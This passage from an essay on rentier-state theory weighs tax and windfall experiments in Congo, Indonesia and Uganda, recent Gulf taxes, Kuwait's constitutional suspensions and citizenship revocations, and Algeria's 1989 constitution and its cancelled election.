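Weigel also reports that 86 percent of the participants from taxed neighborhoods had not paid, which he sees as a sign that people withheld payment while they bargained. But about 88 percent of all owners in those neighborhoods had not paid, so non-payers were no more common among participants than among their neighbors. This suggests that paying made little difference to participation, and that people took part because the state had registered them and asked them for money.

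Another possible explanation is that a government able to send collectors to every house looks more capable, and so more worth lobbying. People in the taxed neighborhoods did come to believe that the government knew more about them and collected more tax. But untaxed residents who lived near a taxed neighborhood, and could have seen the collectors at work, took part no more than other untaxed residents. Weigel concludes that bargaining fits the evidence best, although people who had already paid, and so had nothing left to withhold that year, also took part.

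The governor may have had mixed feelings about the campaign, which raised less than 40 cents per owner because so few people paid. For every hundred owners, he got under $40 and, if they all behaved like the people in the sample, five more owners making demands. The government still considered the campaign a success and resumed it in 2018, after violence had interrupted it. But Weigel suggests that governments that expect this reaction may prefer taxes people hardly notice, such as import duties and sales taxes, which people pay through higher prices.

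### A simulated tax in an oil district

The rentier theory also claims that people watch their government less closely when its money comes from elsewhere. Paler (2012), in *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior*, tested this in Blora, a poor farming district in Indonesia that has oil and gas and gets most of its revenue from the central government. Canvassers visited 1,863 randomly chosen adults in 93 villages in the months before an election for district head in 2010.

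The canvassers paid people for their time and used the money to explain the district's budget. People in one group each received 10,000 rupiah, about $1, and learned that 80 percent of the budget came from central transfers, natural resources and other windfalls. People in the other group each received 14,000 rupiah but then had to give up 4,000 as a simulated tax, which the canvasser presented as 40 percent of the budget. Everyone ended up with 10,000 rupiah, so the groups differed only in whether they had paid something and where they thought the district's money came from.

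In the windfall group, 76 percent of people wanted to learn more about how the district spent its money, compared with 81 percent in the tax group. Everyone also received a postcard on which they could ask the government to do a better job or say they were satisfied. To return it, they had to walk about ten minutes to a mailbox. The tax made no difference to the return rate, which was 79 percent in the windfall group and 78 percent in the tax group.

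The tax did affect what some people wrote. Paler subtracted the number of satisfied cards from the number of critical ones. Among people who had received no figures on government spending, the difference was 71 per hundred people in the windfall group and 77 in the tax group. The tax group returned about three or four more complaints and two or three fewer compliments per hundred people. In both groups, nearly everyone who returned a card was critical.

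Paler told half of each group how the district had spent its budget. About 30 percent had gone to programs and services for citizens, less than most people had expected. Learning this raised the windfall group's score from 71 to 78 but hardly changed the tax group's score. The published version, *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013), concludes that windfall recipients who had this information cared as much about misused money as taxpayers did.

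This result complicates the rentier theory. People in an oil state may demand little of their government partly because they do not know where the money goes. Publishing the budget might then prompt some of the demands for accountability that the theory attributes to taxes.

The experiment was mild, however. Paler changed what people had in mind about their government's money only for the length of a visit. In the previous year, 93 percent of households in the sample had paid at least one real tax, so the windfall group was not untaxed. FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that a team reran Paler's data and code in 2022 and reproduced seven of eight claims. This shows that the calculations are mostly right, but not whether a new experiment would find the same thing.

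### Why a tax might make people angrier

Lucy Martin used laboratory games in Uganda to test a psychological explanation for the link between taxation and accountability. Most people are loss-averse, meaning that losing something hurts them more than gaining it pleases them. A tax takes money they have already earned, so they may experience a leader's greed as a loss. If the money came from oil or aid, they may experience the same greed only as a smaller gain.

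Suppose a leader has 4 coins to give a citizen and keeps 2 of them. If the coins come from abroad and the citizen has 6 of her own, she ends up with 8, a gain of 2 when she could have gained 4. If she instead earned 10 coins, paid 4 in tax and got 2 back, she also ends up with 8, but this is a loss of 2 when she could have broken even. If a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, the leader's greed lowers her satisfaction by 2 units in the first case and 4 in the second, so she should be willing to pay up to twice as much to punish him in the second case.

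In the games, participants could punish a leader at a cost to themselves. Taxation raised their willingness to do so by 12 percent overall, and by 30 percent in the group with the most experience of paying taxes in real life. IPA, the research organization that ran the games in 2012–13, puts the overall effect at 13 percent in its summary, *Taxation and Government Accountability in Uganda*. The summary lists 371 players, all residents of the capital, Kampala.

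Martin's explanation is hard to reconcile with Weigel's findings in Kananga. If the pain of losing earned money drives people to act, those who paid the tax should have taken part more than those who did not, but Weigel found no such difference. Because payers might have been unusual people, he also used the random assignment of collectors, some of whom were better at getting people to pay. Both findings could still be right, since a player who loses coins to a greedy leader has an obvious reason to be angry, while a property owner in Kananga who has just paid $2 does not yet know how the government will spend it.

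De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues argue that people who feel that public money is theirs expect more from the government and demand more accountability. Their evidence comes from games in Uganda and Ghana and a national survey experiment in Uganda. Paler's data fit this argument, since the simulated tax made people more likely to feel that the budget belonged to citizens.

On this account, taxes are only one way to create a feeling of ownership. People might also feel that the oil under their country is theirs. In a 2019 study of Ghana and Uganda, De la Cuesta, Helen Milner, Daniel Nielson and Stephen Knack compared the sources of money and found that people demanded about as much accountability for oil and aid as for taxes. This finding is a serious problem for the rentier theory, at least in countries where people vote and pay some tax. It also fits Okruhlik's observation that untaxed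 Saudis saw their benefits as a right.

### Towns that live on other people's money

Studies of local governments involve much larger sums and observe what officials do. Brazil's federal government gives each municipality a transfer that jumps when its population passes certain thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets more than an almost identical town just below it. Fernanda Brollo and colleagues (2013) compared such towns and found that larger transfers led to more corruption and less educated candidates for mayor. In their explanation, a bigger budget lets a mayor steal more while still providing enough to satisfy voters who cannot see the total.

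Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels (2013) found that Brazilian municipalities receiving oil money reported spending more on public services, but that services, infrastructure and household incomes improved much less than the reported spending would suggest, if at all. Some of the money evidently went missing or did little good.

Neither study shows that voters demanded less because the money was not theirs, since a mayor with twice the budget has more to steal wherever it came from. Lucie Gadenne (2017) came closer to separating the effect of the money's source from that of its amount by comparing Brazilian towns that improved their own tax collection with towns that received larger grants. Towns used additional tax revenue to improve their schools, while additional grants had no such effect. Voters may have watched tax money more closely, but the difference could also come from how reliable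 the income was. Better tax collection brings in money every year, while a grant could disappear next year, so a mayor may reasonably refuse to use it to hire teachers.

A more basic problem is that resource revenue may not replace taxes. *Resource Windfalls and Local Government Behavior* compares neighboring Indonesian districts on either side of provincial borders, before and after a 1999 reform gave some of them a share of resource revenue. It finds that the districts that received the money spent more but did not lower their taxes. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, oil weakens rights most when it replaces taxes, but here the revenue only added to them. Indonesian districts have little power over their own taxes, though, so they are a poor guide to what a national ruler would do.

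Windfalls can also make people compete harder for public money. Paler studied 212 villages in Aceh, an Indonesian province recovering from a separatist war, where arbitrary cutoffs determined how much aid each village received. Former fighters were more likely to take some of the aid for themselves in villages where they were strong and got along badly with civilians. Rentier theory does little to explain this behavior, which is neither silence nor a demand for accountability.

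### New taxes in the Gulf

Several Gulf monarchies have recently begun taxing their subjects more, which the theory says should give those subjects more leverage. In January 2018, Saudi Arabia introduced a 5 percent value-added tax (VAT), a sales tax that businesses collect at each stage of production. It raised the VAT to 15 percent in July 2020, after the pandemic had cut its oil income.

No visible political demands followed inside the kingdom. Days after the tax began, King Salman ordered a monthly allowance of 1,000 riyals for government employees to make up for higher prices, so many families with a state salary lost little at first. The government ended the allowance shortly before it tripled the tax. Saudi exiles founded a party in September 2020 that called for an elected parliament, but the tax did not apply to them, and their main complaints were about arrests, disappearances and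 killings.

The absence of protest is weak evidence of what people wanted. The authorities had arrested many clerics, businessmen and activists in 2017 and 2018, so anyone who wanted to link the tax to representation had good reason to keep quiet. In Kananga, by contrast, the government invited people to complain anonymously.

VAT also gives taxpayers little to bargain with. Owners in Kananga could refuse to pay the collector at the door, and most did. Saudi shoppers pay VAT as part of the price and can avoid it only by buying less. About two in five residents of Saudi Arabia are foreigners, who pay it too but have no political standing there. People may also not notice what they pay. In *Do Indirect Taxes Bite?*, de la Cuesta and colleagues found that governments are less accountable in countries that rely on indirect taxes, such as sales taxes, than in those that rely on direct taxes, such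 as income tax. In a draft of the same work, de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) reported that in games in Uganda, hidden indirect taxes gave people little sense of owning the budget and made them less willing to punish leaders who shared little of it. In their survey, Ugandans often did not notice even very common indirect taxes.

Oman will offer a better test when its personal income tax, the first in the Gulf, begins in 2028. The country introduced VAT in April 2021, and the next month people protested in Sohar and other towns, but they mainly wanted jobs, and the sultan responded by promising thousands of them. The income tax, which he decreed in 2025, is 5 percent of annual income above 42,000 rials (about $109,000). People will see exactly what they pay, but officials expect the tax to affect only about 1 percent of the population, which is the group whose taxes matter if Boucoyannis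 is right.

In January 2018, according to the official account, eleven Saudi princes gathered at a palace in Riyadh to protest an order that ended state payment of their water and electricity bills. The authorities arrested them. Although they belonged to the ruling family and were asking for money rather than a say in government, their protest gained them nothing.

A more visible tax can provoke protest, as it did in Jordan, a monarchy with little oil. In 2018 professional associations called a strike against a bill that would have made more people pay income tax. The prime minister resigned and his successor withdrew the bill, though a milder version passed later that year. Jordanians had unions and associations that could organize them, and they won a better tax law, but the king kept the power to choose the prime minister.

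### From demands to rights

In the theory, the state asks for money, people demand something in return, the ruler concedes it, and the concession lasts. The experiments test only the second step. Weigel did not measure how the provincial government responded, because officials provide roads and water to areas larger than a neighborhood and decide on them over years. Nobody in these experiments gained a right, and most of the outcomes are stated attitudes, choices in a game, or cards dropped in a box.

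The sums were also small, and the studies covered short periods. A $2 bill is a day's income in Kananga, but residents were billed only once, and 4,000 rupiah is less than half a dollar. Larger taxes might produce stronger demands, or they might lead people to hide their property and avoid officials. Unlike a king, a provincial governor has no army and cannot suspend the national constitution, so his critics risk less, though they can also achieve less.

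The comparison is also limited because Kananga's government added a tax, while an oil state removes taxes or never imposes them. A tax on a few companies, whether they pump oil or run AI systems, would not bring collectors to people's homes either. To find out whether people give up their demands when a tax ends, researchers would have to abolish one at random and measure the effect over time.

IPA notes that direct taxation of poor Ugandans has fallen in recent years, and that politicians often timed the cuts to win support. If voters reward a leader for abolishing their taxes, they either do not know that paying taxes gives them leverage or do not think the leverage is worth the money.

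## Kuwait: a written constitution suspended three times

Kuwait has no personal income tax, so its citizens have never been able to put much pressure on the government by withholding taxes. Yet for most of the past six decades they have had an elected parliament that could reject laws, question ministers and refuse an heir to the throne. Three emirs have suspended parliament and parts of the constitution. The first two suspensions ended with the constitution restored unchanged, and the third has been in effect since May 2024.

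### Why an emir with oil accepted a constitution

Kuwait became independent of Britain in June 1961, when the emir, Abdullah al-Salem al-Sabah, held both executive and legislative power. He called an election for a constituent assembly, and after two postponements voters chose its twenty members on December 30, two from each district, according to Al-Arabi's *The Kuwaiti Constitution Fifty Years On*. *Will Kuwait's Parliamentary Democracy Be Restored, Reformed, or Repudiated?* (Al Jasser and Brown, 2025) describes the drafting body as two-thirds elected and one-third drawn from the ruling family. The emir promulgated the constitution in 1962.

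The emir kept the power to appoint and dismiss the prime minister, command the army and dissolve the assembly. The constitution, available in English as Constitute Project's *Kuwait 1962 (reinst. 1992)*, requires the assembly's fifty elected members to ratify every law and approve the budget. Any member can interrogate a minister, and a majority can remove one. They cannot remove the prime minister directly, but if they declare that they cannot work with him, the emir must either dismiss him or dissolve the assembly. If a new assembly repeats the declaration, the prime minister must leave office.

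Kuwait's constitution protects personal liberty, opinion, the press, private meetings, unions, petitions and property, and it bans torture. It also promises schooling, medical care and work. Many of these rights hold only "within the limits of the law" or on conditions that the law sets. Leaving the limits to the law seemed reasonably safe while no law could pass without the assembly.

Rentier theory gives no obvious reason for a ruler with plentiful oil to accept a constitution. Alnafisi's doctoral thesis, *Critical Perspectives on the Evolution of a Rentier Constitutional State* (2013), draws on archives to argue that oil helped bring Kuwait's constitution about by making a small state important to outsiders, above all to Britain, which had oil interests there and a leading role in its internal affairs. Alnafisi also argues that policymakers were not only buying support but acting on ideas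 about tradition, social justice and what citizens were owed.

The political scientist Michael Herb, in *The Wages of Oil* (2014), puts more weight on Iraq's claim to Kuwait, made within days of Kuwaiti independence. The claim gave the emir good reason to show the world that Kuwaitis wanted a separate state. He needed their consent, though not their money, and a constitution was a way to get it.

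### The first suspension, 1976 to 1981

The first suspension came in 1976, according to Brown's *Kuwait in Suspended Animation* (2024), the energy newsletter MEES and Amnesty International's *Kuwait: Authorities must end wave of repression against critics* (2024). Al Jasser and Brown later dated it to 1978, but that must be wrong, because the emir who ordered the suspension, Sabah al-Salem, died on the last day of 1977.

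Accounts of the cause also differ. MEES blames the emir's frustration with members who interrogated his ministers, while Al Jasser and Brown stress a quarrel over the succession. The emir was ill, and the crown prince, Jaber al-Ahmad, wanted Saad al-Abdullah to be the next crown prince, but most of parliament favored someone else. Without a parliament, Saad got the post. These explanations are compatible, since a parliament with a vote on the succession is most inconvenient when the ruling family is divided.

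Nobody resisted the suspension at first. The emir promised to amend the constitution and then restore it, but the amendments failed, and parliament returned in 1981 under the old text. Brown attributes its return to pressure inside Kuwait. Al Jasser and Brown add that it helped Jaber, by then emir, to settle the succession. A shortage of money can't have been the reason, because oil prices were near a record high.

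### 1986, the occupation and the pledge made in exile

In 1982 Kuwait's unofficial stock market, the Souk al-Manakh, collapsed. People accused members of the ruling family of corruption, and Emir Jaber suspended parliament in 1986 when it was about to open an investigation.

The second suspension met more opposition than the first, though the opposition took time to form. Dismissed members built a protest movement, which led to unrest in 1988. When the rulers moved to replace parliament with a different assembly, much of Kuwaiti society rejected the idea. By the summer of 1990 the opposition had not stopped this plan or forced the ruling family to bring parliament back.

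Then Iraq invaded and the ruling family fled. At a meeting in exile, the family agreed with leading Kuwaitis, including opposition figures, to restore the constitution in full after liberation. The United States, whose forces did much to drive Iraq out, pressed the family to keep its word. The family gave up its substitute assembly, and Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992. MEES counts the suspension as ending in 1991, the year of liberation, but Amnesty and the Constitute Project use 1992.

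The bargain didn't involve taxes, because the government in exile lived on its foreign investments and didn't need its subjects' money even after losing its oil fields. It needed foreign armies, and it needed Kuwaitis to confirm that it was still their legitimate government, which the opposition could refuse to do. Once the emir was home, he no longer needed that endorsement and could have broken his pledge to restore the constitution, much as the Stuart kings broke promises to lenders who had already paid. American pressure mattered because it continued after the bargain.

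In the worked example of two rulers, Ruler B, who lived on oil, gained 10 from closing the newspapers at a cost of 4.5. Suppose breaking the constitution also adds a 10 percent chance that his protector will stand aside and an invader will take his oil income of 95. His expected cost rises by 9.5 to 14, so he keeps the constitution. If the protector will defend him whatever he does, his cost stays at 4.5. Foreign protection can therefore help or harm written rights, depending on what the protector asks for.

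### Thirty-two years of parliament

The restored parliament was livelier and more divided than the old one. It exposed corruption and allowed freer political debate than almost anywhere else in the region. Members forced ministers from office and succeeded in having the posts of crown prince and prime minister separated. Combining the posts had kept the head of government somewhat out of their reach. In 2011 a protest movement demanded the resignation of the prime minister, a senior member of the ruling family, and the emir accepted his resignation.

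The emirs often responded to a quarrel with parliament by calling an election, which the constitution allowed, but the new parliament usually resumed the quarrel. Brown, who followed Kuwaiti politics for years, thinks the system gave too many people a veto, which made decisions hard to reach. He adds that rival members of the ruling family backed rival politicians, so the family caused some of the deadlock.

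According to the German broadcaster DW, the deadlock also kept the state from borrowing, which left the government short of cash for public salaries despite its enormous oil income. In England after 1688, by contrast, Parliament made it easier for William III to borrow, so he had a financial reason to keep it. A Kuwaiti emir got no taxes from parliament and could not borrow because of it.

### May 2024, article by article

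Sheikh Meshal al-Ahmad became emir in December 2023. In February 2024 he dissolved parliament under Article 107. *Amiri decree dissolves Nat'l Assembly*, the official notice from Al Diwan Al Amiri, cites improper language toward the emir as the reason. On April 4 Kuwaitis voted for the fourth time in four years and elected a parliament dominated by the opposition. On May 10, four days before it was due to meet, the emir dissolved it too and suspended seven articles of the constitution, in whole or part, for up to four years.

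Star Vision News published the order in English, and the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat listed the same articles.

| Article | The rule | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | The emir and the assembly share the power to make laws | The emir and his cabinet make them |
| 56, paragraphs 2 and 3 | Ministers come from the assembly or elsewhere, and number at most a third of its members | No cap on the size of the cabinet |
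| 71, paragraph 2 | Decrees issued in the assembly's absence lapse unless it later approves them | Decrees last without approval |
| 79 | Every law needs the assembly's ratification | Laws take effect by decree |
| 107 | An election must follow a dissolution within two months, or the old assembly returns | No election is due |
| 174 | Amending the constitution needs the assembly's agreement | The emir can choose another route |
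| 181 | Nobody may suspend the constitution except under martial law | The ban itself no longer applies |

Articles 107 and 181 were meant to stop an emir from ruling indefinitely without an assembly. Under Article 107, members of the dissolved assembly would have recovered their full powers in July 2024. Article 181, which restricts suspension of the constitution, was still in force when the emir signed the order, so suspending it was itself a breach. His predecessors had done the same, and Brown found the 2024 order almost identical in wording to the 1976 order.

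Another article of the order transferred the assembly's powers to the emir and cabinet. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* points out that this left no clear way to reconstitute the assembly.

None of the seven suspended articles contains a right. The constitution still includes freedom of opinion, the press, assembly and petition, as well as promises of schooling and work, and a researcher coding the text would count them all. But those rights hold only within the limits of the law, and the emir now makes the law, so he can narrow them without changing the articles in which they appear. Article 134 likewise allows taxes to be imposed only by law, so he could now tax Kuwaitis by decree.

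### The emir's reasons

The emir gave his reasons in a televised speech, which The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait’s National Assembly dissolved, constitution articles suspended for four years* prints in English. He accused members of parliament of threatening inquiries to get a minister reinstated, objecting to his cabinet nominees and interfering in his choice of crown prince. He said their spending proposals squandered public money. He said corruption had spread to the security services, the economy and even the courts, and that parliamentary pressure had led to the release of people convicted of treason.

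He said, "I will never permit democracy to be manipulated to undermine the state." DAWN's *A Crisis of Statelessness* quotes a March 2025 speech in which he described his measures as treatment for "a chronic disease" in Kuwait's democratic practice.

The emir's complaint was partly fair, since the deadlock was real and many Kuwaitis were tired of it. The Belfer Center's *Kuwait's Suspended Parliament* connects the suspension to contested reforms meant to make the country less dependent on oil. The emir was also right that the choice of prime minister was his. He acknowledged that other authorities have a constitutional role in the succession once the emir has nominated a crown prince.

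About a month later he appointed Sheikh Sabah al-Khalid as crown prince without a vote in parliament. Article 4, which requires a majority of the assembly to accept the heir, was not among the seven articles he had suspended. The only clause that could justify the appointment was the one that gave him and his cabinet the assembly's powers, which in effect let him approve his own nominee. He also gained power over his relatives. Al Jasser and Brown note that several senior members of the ruling family lost their positions and a former interior and defense minister went to prison.

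### Who is a Kuwaiti

Under Article 27, the state can withdraw nationality only within the limits of the law. Since 2024 the government has withdrawn it on a scale that Al Jasser and Brown call unprecedented. It began with people accused of forging family ties to a citizen, then moved on to women who had legally become citizens by marrying Kuwaitis, and to singers, artists and others naturalized for their services to the country. AFP reports in *Kuwait strips naturalised citizens of voting rights*, published by The Straits Times, that the government revoked citizenships it had granted to wives since 1987.

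The number of people who have lost Kuwaiti citizenship is uncertain. Al Jasser and Brown gave a figure of more than 40,000 in March 2025, and bne IntelliNews' *Kuwait citizenship purge tops 50,000 as new decree tightens revocation rules* (2026) reported more than 50,000 by April 2026. Campaigners estimate 200,000 or 250,000. Part of the difference comes from dependents who lose their nationality along with a relative. The New Arab (2026) put the number stripped directly at over 35,000 and the total affected at several times that. According to Middle East Eye's *Kuwait citizenship crackdown leaves widows stateless and critics in exile*, the government stopped announcing figures regularly in September 2025.

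Kuwait has continued to revoke citizenship, from more than 2,000 people in June 2026 and another 415 in October, including the billionaire Mahmoud Haidar, according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of 415 people in latest crackdown* (2026). Fifty thousand people would be about one in thirty of Kuwait's citizens, who number roughly 1.5 million according to The National's *Kuwait revokes citizenship of more than 2,000 people in latest crackdown* (2026).

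Expelling a citizen saves Kuwait's government money, whereas a government that lives on taxes would lose a taxpayer. Kuwait's oil revenue in the year to March 2026 was 13.58 billion dinars, or about 9,050 dinars for each of 1.5 million citizens. With 50,000 fewer citizens, it would be about 9,370 each. The government gives fraud and illegal dual nationality as its reasons for the expulsions, and nothing shows that it set out to save money. But the emir said in May 2024 that people who used the country's resources without entitlement had deprived deserving Kuwaitis of them.

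The interior minister, who runs the campaign, has argued that parliament blocked earlier attempts to deal with the problem, according to Semafor's *Kuwait deports thousands of foreign workers in nationality crackdown* (2026). Al Jasser and Brown, who criticize the campaign, also think it could not have happened with parliament sitting. If both are right, parliament had been protecting tens of thousands of people.

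The courts have not replaced that protection. A court classified nationality decisions as sovereign acts, which judges leave to the government. Decree-Law 52, issued in April 2026, added this classification to the nationality law, as Pavithran reports in *Kuwait issues major amendments to citizenship law under new decree*. Article 27 is still in force, but the emir writes the law that limits him, and judges may not check whether his officials have followed it.

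Decree-Law 52 also classed the children of naturalized citizens as naturalized in most cases. That mattered more in August, when the emir barred naturalized Kuwaitis from voting, in a decree that Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) identifies as Decree-Law 79/2026. They could previously vote after thirty years, though they could not stand for parliament. New Lines Magazine's *Kuwait Is Stripping Its People of Citizenship at an Unprecedented Rate* reports that their descendants stay naturalized in perpetuity, so the voting ban extends to later generations.

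This is hard to reconcile with Article 29, which forbids discrimination among people by origin or gender, and which the emir did not suspend. But the constitution has always reserved seats in parliament for people who are Kuwaiti by origin. Analysts who spoke to AFP suggested that the government may want a smaller electorate after years of political crisis. In the terms of selectorate theory, the emir is shrinking the group with a say in choosing leaders. He would have little reason to do that if he never meant to hold another election, so the decree may be a sign that he expects parliament to return in some form.

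New Lines also reports that the government stopped its weekly announcements of revocations when the war on Iran began in February 2026 and Iranian missiles and drones were hitting Kuwait. Within days of the ceasefire, it stripped more than 2,000 people of citizenship. On a much smaller scale, the pause resembles what happened in 1990, when the government was also more careful with its people while it was in danger.

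### Critics in court

Prosecutions of politicians began within weeks of the suspension. Amnesty counted five by June 2024, all for criticizing the system of government. On May 22 a court gave Mesaed al-Quraifah, a parliamentary candidate, four years in prison for an election speech that criticized the ruling family's involvement in politics.

The largest group of judgments came in September 2026. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights, a campaigning group, lists them in *Kuwait: Court of Cassation issues prison sentences for large number of MPs* (2026). Several arose from posts about a 2023 rule that required citizens and residents to give fingerprints and face scans. On September 5 Kuwait's highest court sentenced five former members of parliament to between one and three years in prison, on charges that included spreading false news, insulting judges and challenging the emir's powers. Two of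 the five are abroad, including Musallam al-Barrak, a prominent opposition figure.

The court also overturned the acquittals of fifteen other people, twelve of them former members. It found them guilty but imposed no sentence, and required each to post bail of 1,000 dinars. Three days later an appeals court upheld an eight-year prison sentence for another former member, Mohammed al-Mutairi. The original acquittals suggest that some lower judges still ruled against the prosecution.

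These cases weaken the people best placed to organize opposition. In March 2025 Al Jasser and Brown thought that the citizenship campaign was the issue most likely to unite Islamists, liberals and others who normally distrust each other. They named Muhannad al-Sayer among the former members who had started to write and visit social gatherings, and Saleh al-Mulla among those who had objected to the withdrawals. Both are among the five the court sent to prison. Weingast argued that a constitution helps people agree on when to resist together. Kuwaitis had such a text and a widely shared grievance, but those who acted first now risked severe punishment.

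Kuwait can punish critics by revoking their nationality as well as by imprisoning them. GCHR's *Authorities continue to use nationality as a political weapon against dissidents* describes al-Hussainan, a critic in London who handed the Kuwaiti embassy a letter to the emir on July 28, 2026, asking for justice for herself and her relatives. Article 45 allows any individual to write to the authorities. That evening she learned of a decision to revoke her citizenship. The account comes from an organization that supports her, and the timing does not prove that the letter caused the decision.

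### The revision that was promised

The emir's 2024 order gave an expert committee six months to propose constitutional amendments, which would then go to the cabinet and the emir, and within four years to a referendum or a parliament. The six months ended in November 2024. In March 2025 Al Jasser and Brown wrote that the government had so far ignored the promise, and it does not appear to have published any draft by late 2026. The four years end in May 2028.

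One limit on amendments formally remains. A clause just before Article 176, reproduced in the legal database CYRILLA, allows changes to the guarantees of liberty and equality only to increase them. The emir did not suspend this clause, but he did suspend parliament's role in approving amendments, so a committee that ignored the clause would face a referendum at most.

Al Jasser and Brown expect any large change to wait for the next emir. Meshal was 84 when they wrote, and in November 2026 he returned from medical checks in the United States that the cabinet called routine and reassuring, according to Kuwait News. Al Jasser and Brown think his successor may restore parliament because he will need support while he chooses his own heir. By sidelining most of his relatives, Meshal has lost some of the family backing that usually steadies a Gulf monarchy. If Al Jasser and Brown are right, the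 pressure to reopen parliament will come from inside the palace, as it partly did in 1981.

### Did oil make suspension cheap?

Oil wealth may help explain why Kuwait's emirs could suspend the constitution. Oil provides more than 80 percent of the government's revenue, so taxpayers could not punish the emir by hiding their money. About 80 percent of working Kuwaitis have public sector jobs, so a general strike would be expensive for them and do little damage to oil income. The first two suspensions met no immediate resistance. The emir has also kept paying salaries and subsidies while prosecuting his critics, which fits the prediction that rights that help people organize will weaken first.

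Kuwait has had oil throughout, and parliament has sat for about fifty of the years since 1962. The presence of oil therefore can't by itself explain why emirs closed parliament three times and reopened it twice. Changes in oil income don't explain it either. If rulers bargain when they are short of money, they should close parliament in rich years and reopen it in poor ones. The first suspension fits this pattern, since it came after the price rises of the 1970s. But parliament returned in 1981 near the top of the market, the second suspension came in 1986 just after prices had collapsed, and the third came after a decade of frequent deficits.

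Herb's comparison of Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates adds a second objection. Both are small monarchies with few citizens and enormous oil wealth, yet Kuwait had an elected parliament that could remove ministers, while the Emirates had a federal council that could only advise. Rents cannot explain the difference. Herb attributes it to politics, especially the Iraqi threat, which gave the Kuwaiti emir a reason to seek his people's support.

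He also argues that the difference had economic consequences. Most Kuwaiti voters work for the state and gain little from private firms that mainly hire foreigners, so their representatives defended public salaries and obstructed business projects. The emir's complaint about wasteful spending proposals is partly about this. Rulers in the Emirates, with no such parliament to satisfy, could back developers and diversify faster. Kuwait's experience suggests that an elected parliament may not be enough to make a rentier state depend less on its rents, because the voters live on those rents too.

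Herb explains why Kuwait had a constitution to suspend, and the rentier argument explains why so few people could punish the emir for suspending it. Events since 2024 support the rentier argument better than earlier ones did. Even so, Kuwaitis got their parliament back twice without having taxes to withhold, once when the ruling family was settling a succession and once when it had lost the country. In 2024 the emir was in no comparable trouble. Outside influence had also changed direction. Al Jasser and Brown describe strong support in the region for a more autocratic Kuwait, and neighbors may be helping with surveillance technology. Qatar gave up its own elections six months after Kuwait's suspension.

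Kuwait's money has not yet run out, so it is unknown what would happen if it did. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 cut exports for a time, and the government still did not reopen parliament. But neither this government nor any earlier emir has had to ask Kuwaitis for an income tax to cover their own salaries.

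## Algeria, Venezuela, Botswana and Norway: how guarantees fared as resource income changed

Algeria, Venezuela, Botswana and Norway allow a rough comparison of whether rights hold up better when they are established before resource income arrives. Kuwait's history can't show this, because it exported oil for sixteen years before it had a constitution. Norway's constitution was 157 years old when its oil income began, and Botswana's was five years old when its diamond income began. Venezuela was a dictatorship when it became a large oil exporter in the 1920s, and France still ruled Algeria when prospectors found oil there in 1956. Prices have since risen and collapsed several times, so it is also possible to compare how each government treated its promises in rich and poor years.

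| Country | Rents began | Main guarantees | Rough resource share of state revenue | When income fell | When income rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Late 1950s | 1989 | 44 percent in 1985, 24 percent in 1986 | New rights in 1989, election canceled in 1992 | Presidential term limit removed in 2008 |
| Venezuela | 1920s | 1947, 1961, 1999 | From about a third to over four-fifths | Riots and killings in 1989, heavy repression after 2014 | Government took over the top court in 2004 |
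| Botswana | 1971 | 1966 | About half in the late 1980s, a third in the 2010s | Ruling party lost an election and left office in 2024 | Most rights held, but not those of the San |
| Norway | 1971 | 1814 | From about a tenth to two-fifths | Rights held | Rights held |

### Algeria: new rights in a poor year

After independence in 1962 the National Liberation Front (FLN), which had fought the war against France, ruled as the only legal party. In 1971 its government took control of the French companies' oil business. The 1976 constitution promised free speech and assembly but added that nobody could use them to undermine the socialist revolution.

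In 1986 the price of oil fell from about $27 a barrel to about $14. Almost all of Algeria's export earnings came from oil and gas, so the government lost half of its oil taxes and the money it needed to import food and other goods. In October 1988, after strikes in the industrial suburbs of Algiers, young people attacked ministries, party offices and state shops. Soldiers fired on them, killing 159 people by the official count and about 500 by others.

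President Chadli Bendjedid responded with a new constitution, which voters approved on February 23, 1989. He did not consult the National Assembly, although the old constitution required him to. *Constitution algérienne du 23 février 1989* (1989) guarantees freedom of expression, association and assembly in Article 39. Article 40 ended the FLN's monopoly by recognizing a right to create political associations, though nobody may use that right against national unity or the sovereignty of the people. Officials need a judge's warrant to seize a publication. Citizens may form unions and strike, but a law can forbid strikes in vital public services.

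Bendjedid gave his people rights after he lost his rents, which resembles the fiscal bargain, but he got no taxes in return. The article on taxation requires only that a law authorize each tax and that people pay according to their means. Bendjedid was trying to end the unrest, and some historians think he also wanted new parties to weaken his rivals inside the FLN.

The Islamic Salvation Front (FIS), one of the new parties, won the local elections of 1990. In the first round of the parliamentary election, on December 26, 1991, it won 188 of 430 seats, 28 short of a majority. On January 11, five days before the second round, the generals made Bendjedid resign. The next day the High Security Council, which under the constitution could only advise the president, canceled the election.

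The speaker of the assembly should have become acting president, but Bendjedid had dissolved the assembly a week earlier. The constitution set out who took over if a president died while there was no assembly, but not if he resigned. The generals chose a committee to take over instead. In February it declared a state of emergency that lasted nineteen years, and in March a court dissolved the FIS. Estimates of the death toll in the civil war that followed range from 100,000 to 200,000.

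Many Algerians supported cancelling the election. Some FIS leaders had called democracy un-Islamic, and the main union federation, secular parties and women's groups called for an end to the vote. They believed they were protecting the constitution's guarantees from a party that was about to use them to win power. Weingast's coordination problem was especially severe here because citizens disagreed about which side threatened those guarantees.

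The state was still almost bankrupt, and payments on foreign debt took around 70 percent of its export earnings. A shortage of money had helped produce the 1989 constitution but did not protect it three years later.

The presidential term limit followed oil prices more closely. A 1996 revision limited presidents to two terms. Parliament abolished the limit in November 2008, months after oil had reached a record price, so that Abdelaziz Bouteflika could run again. It restored the limit in early 2016, when oil was at its cheapest in over a decade, but did not count the terms he had already served. He was seeking a fifth term when mass protests began on February 22, 2019, and he resigned in April after the army withdrew its support. The preamble of the next constitution (Constitute Project, *Algeria 2020*, 2020) mentions the protest movement approvingly, although the government that wrote it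 was prosecuting the movement's members at the time.

### Venezuela: democracy on oil income

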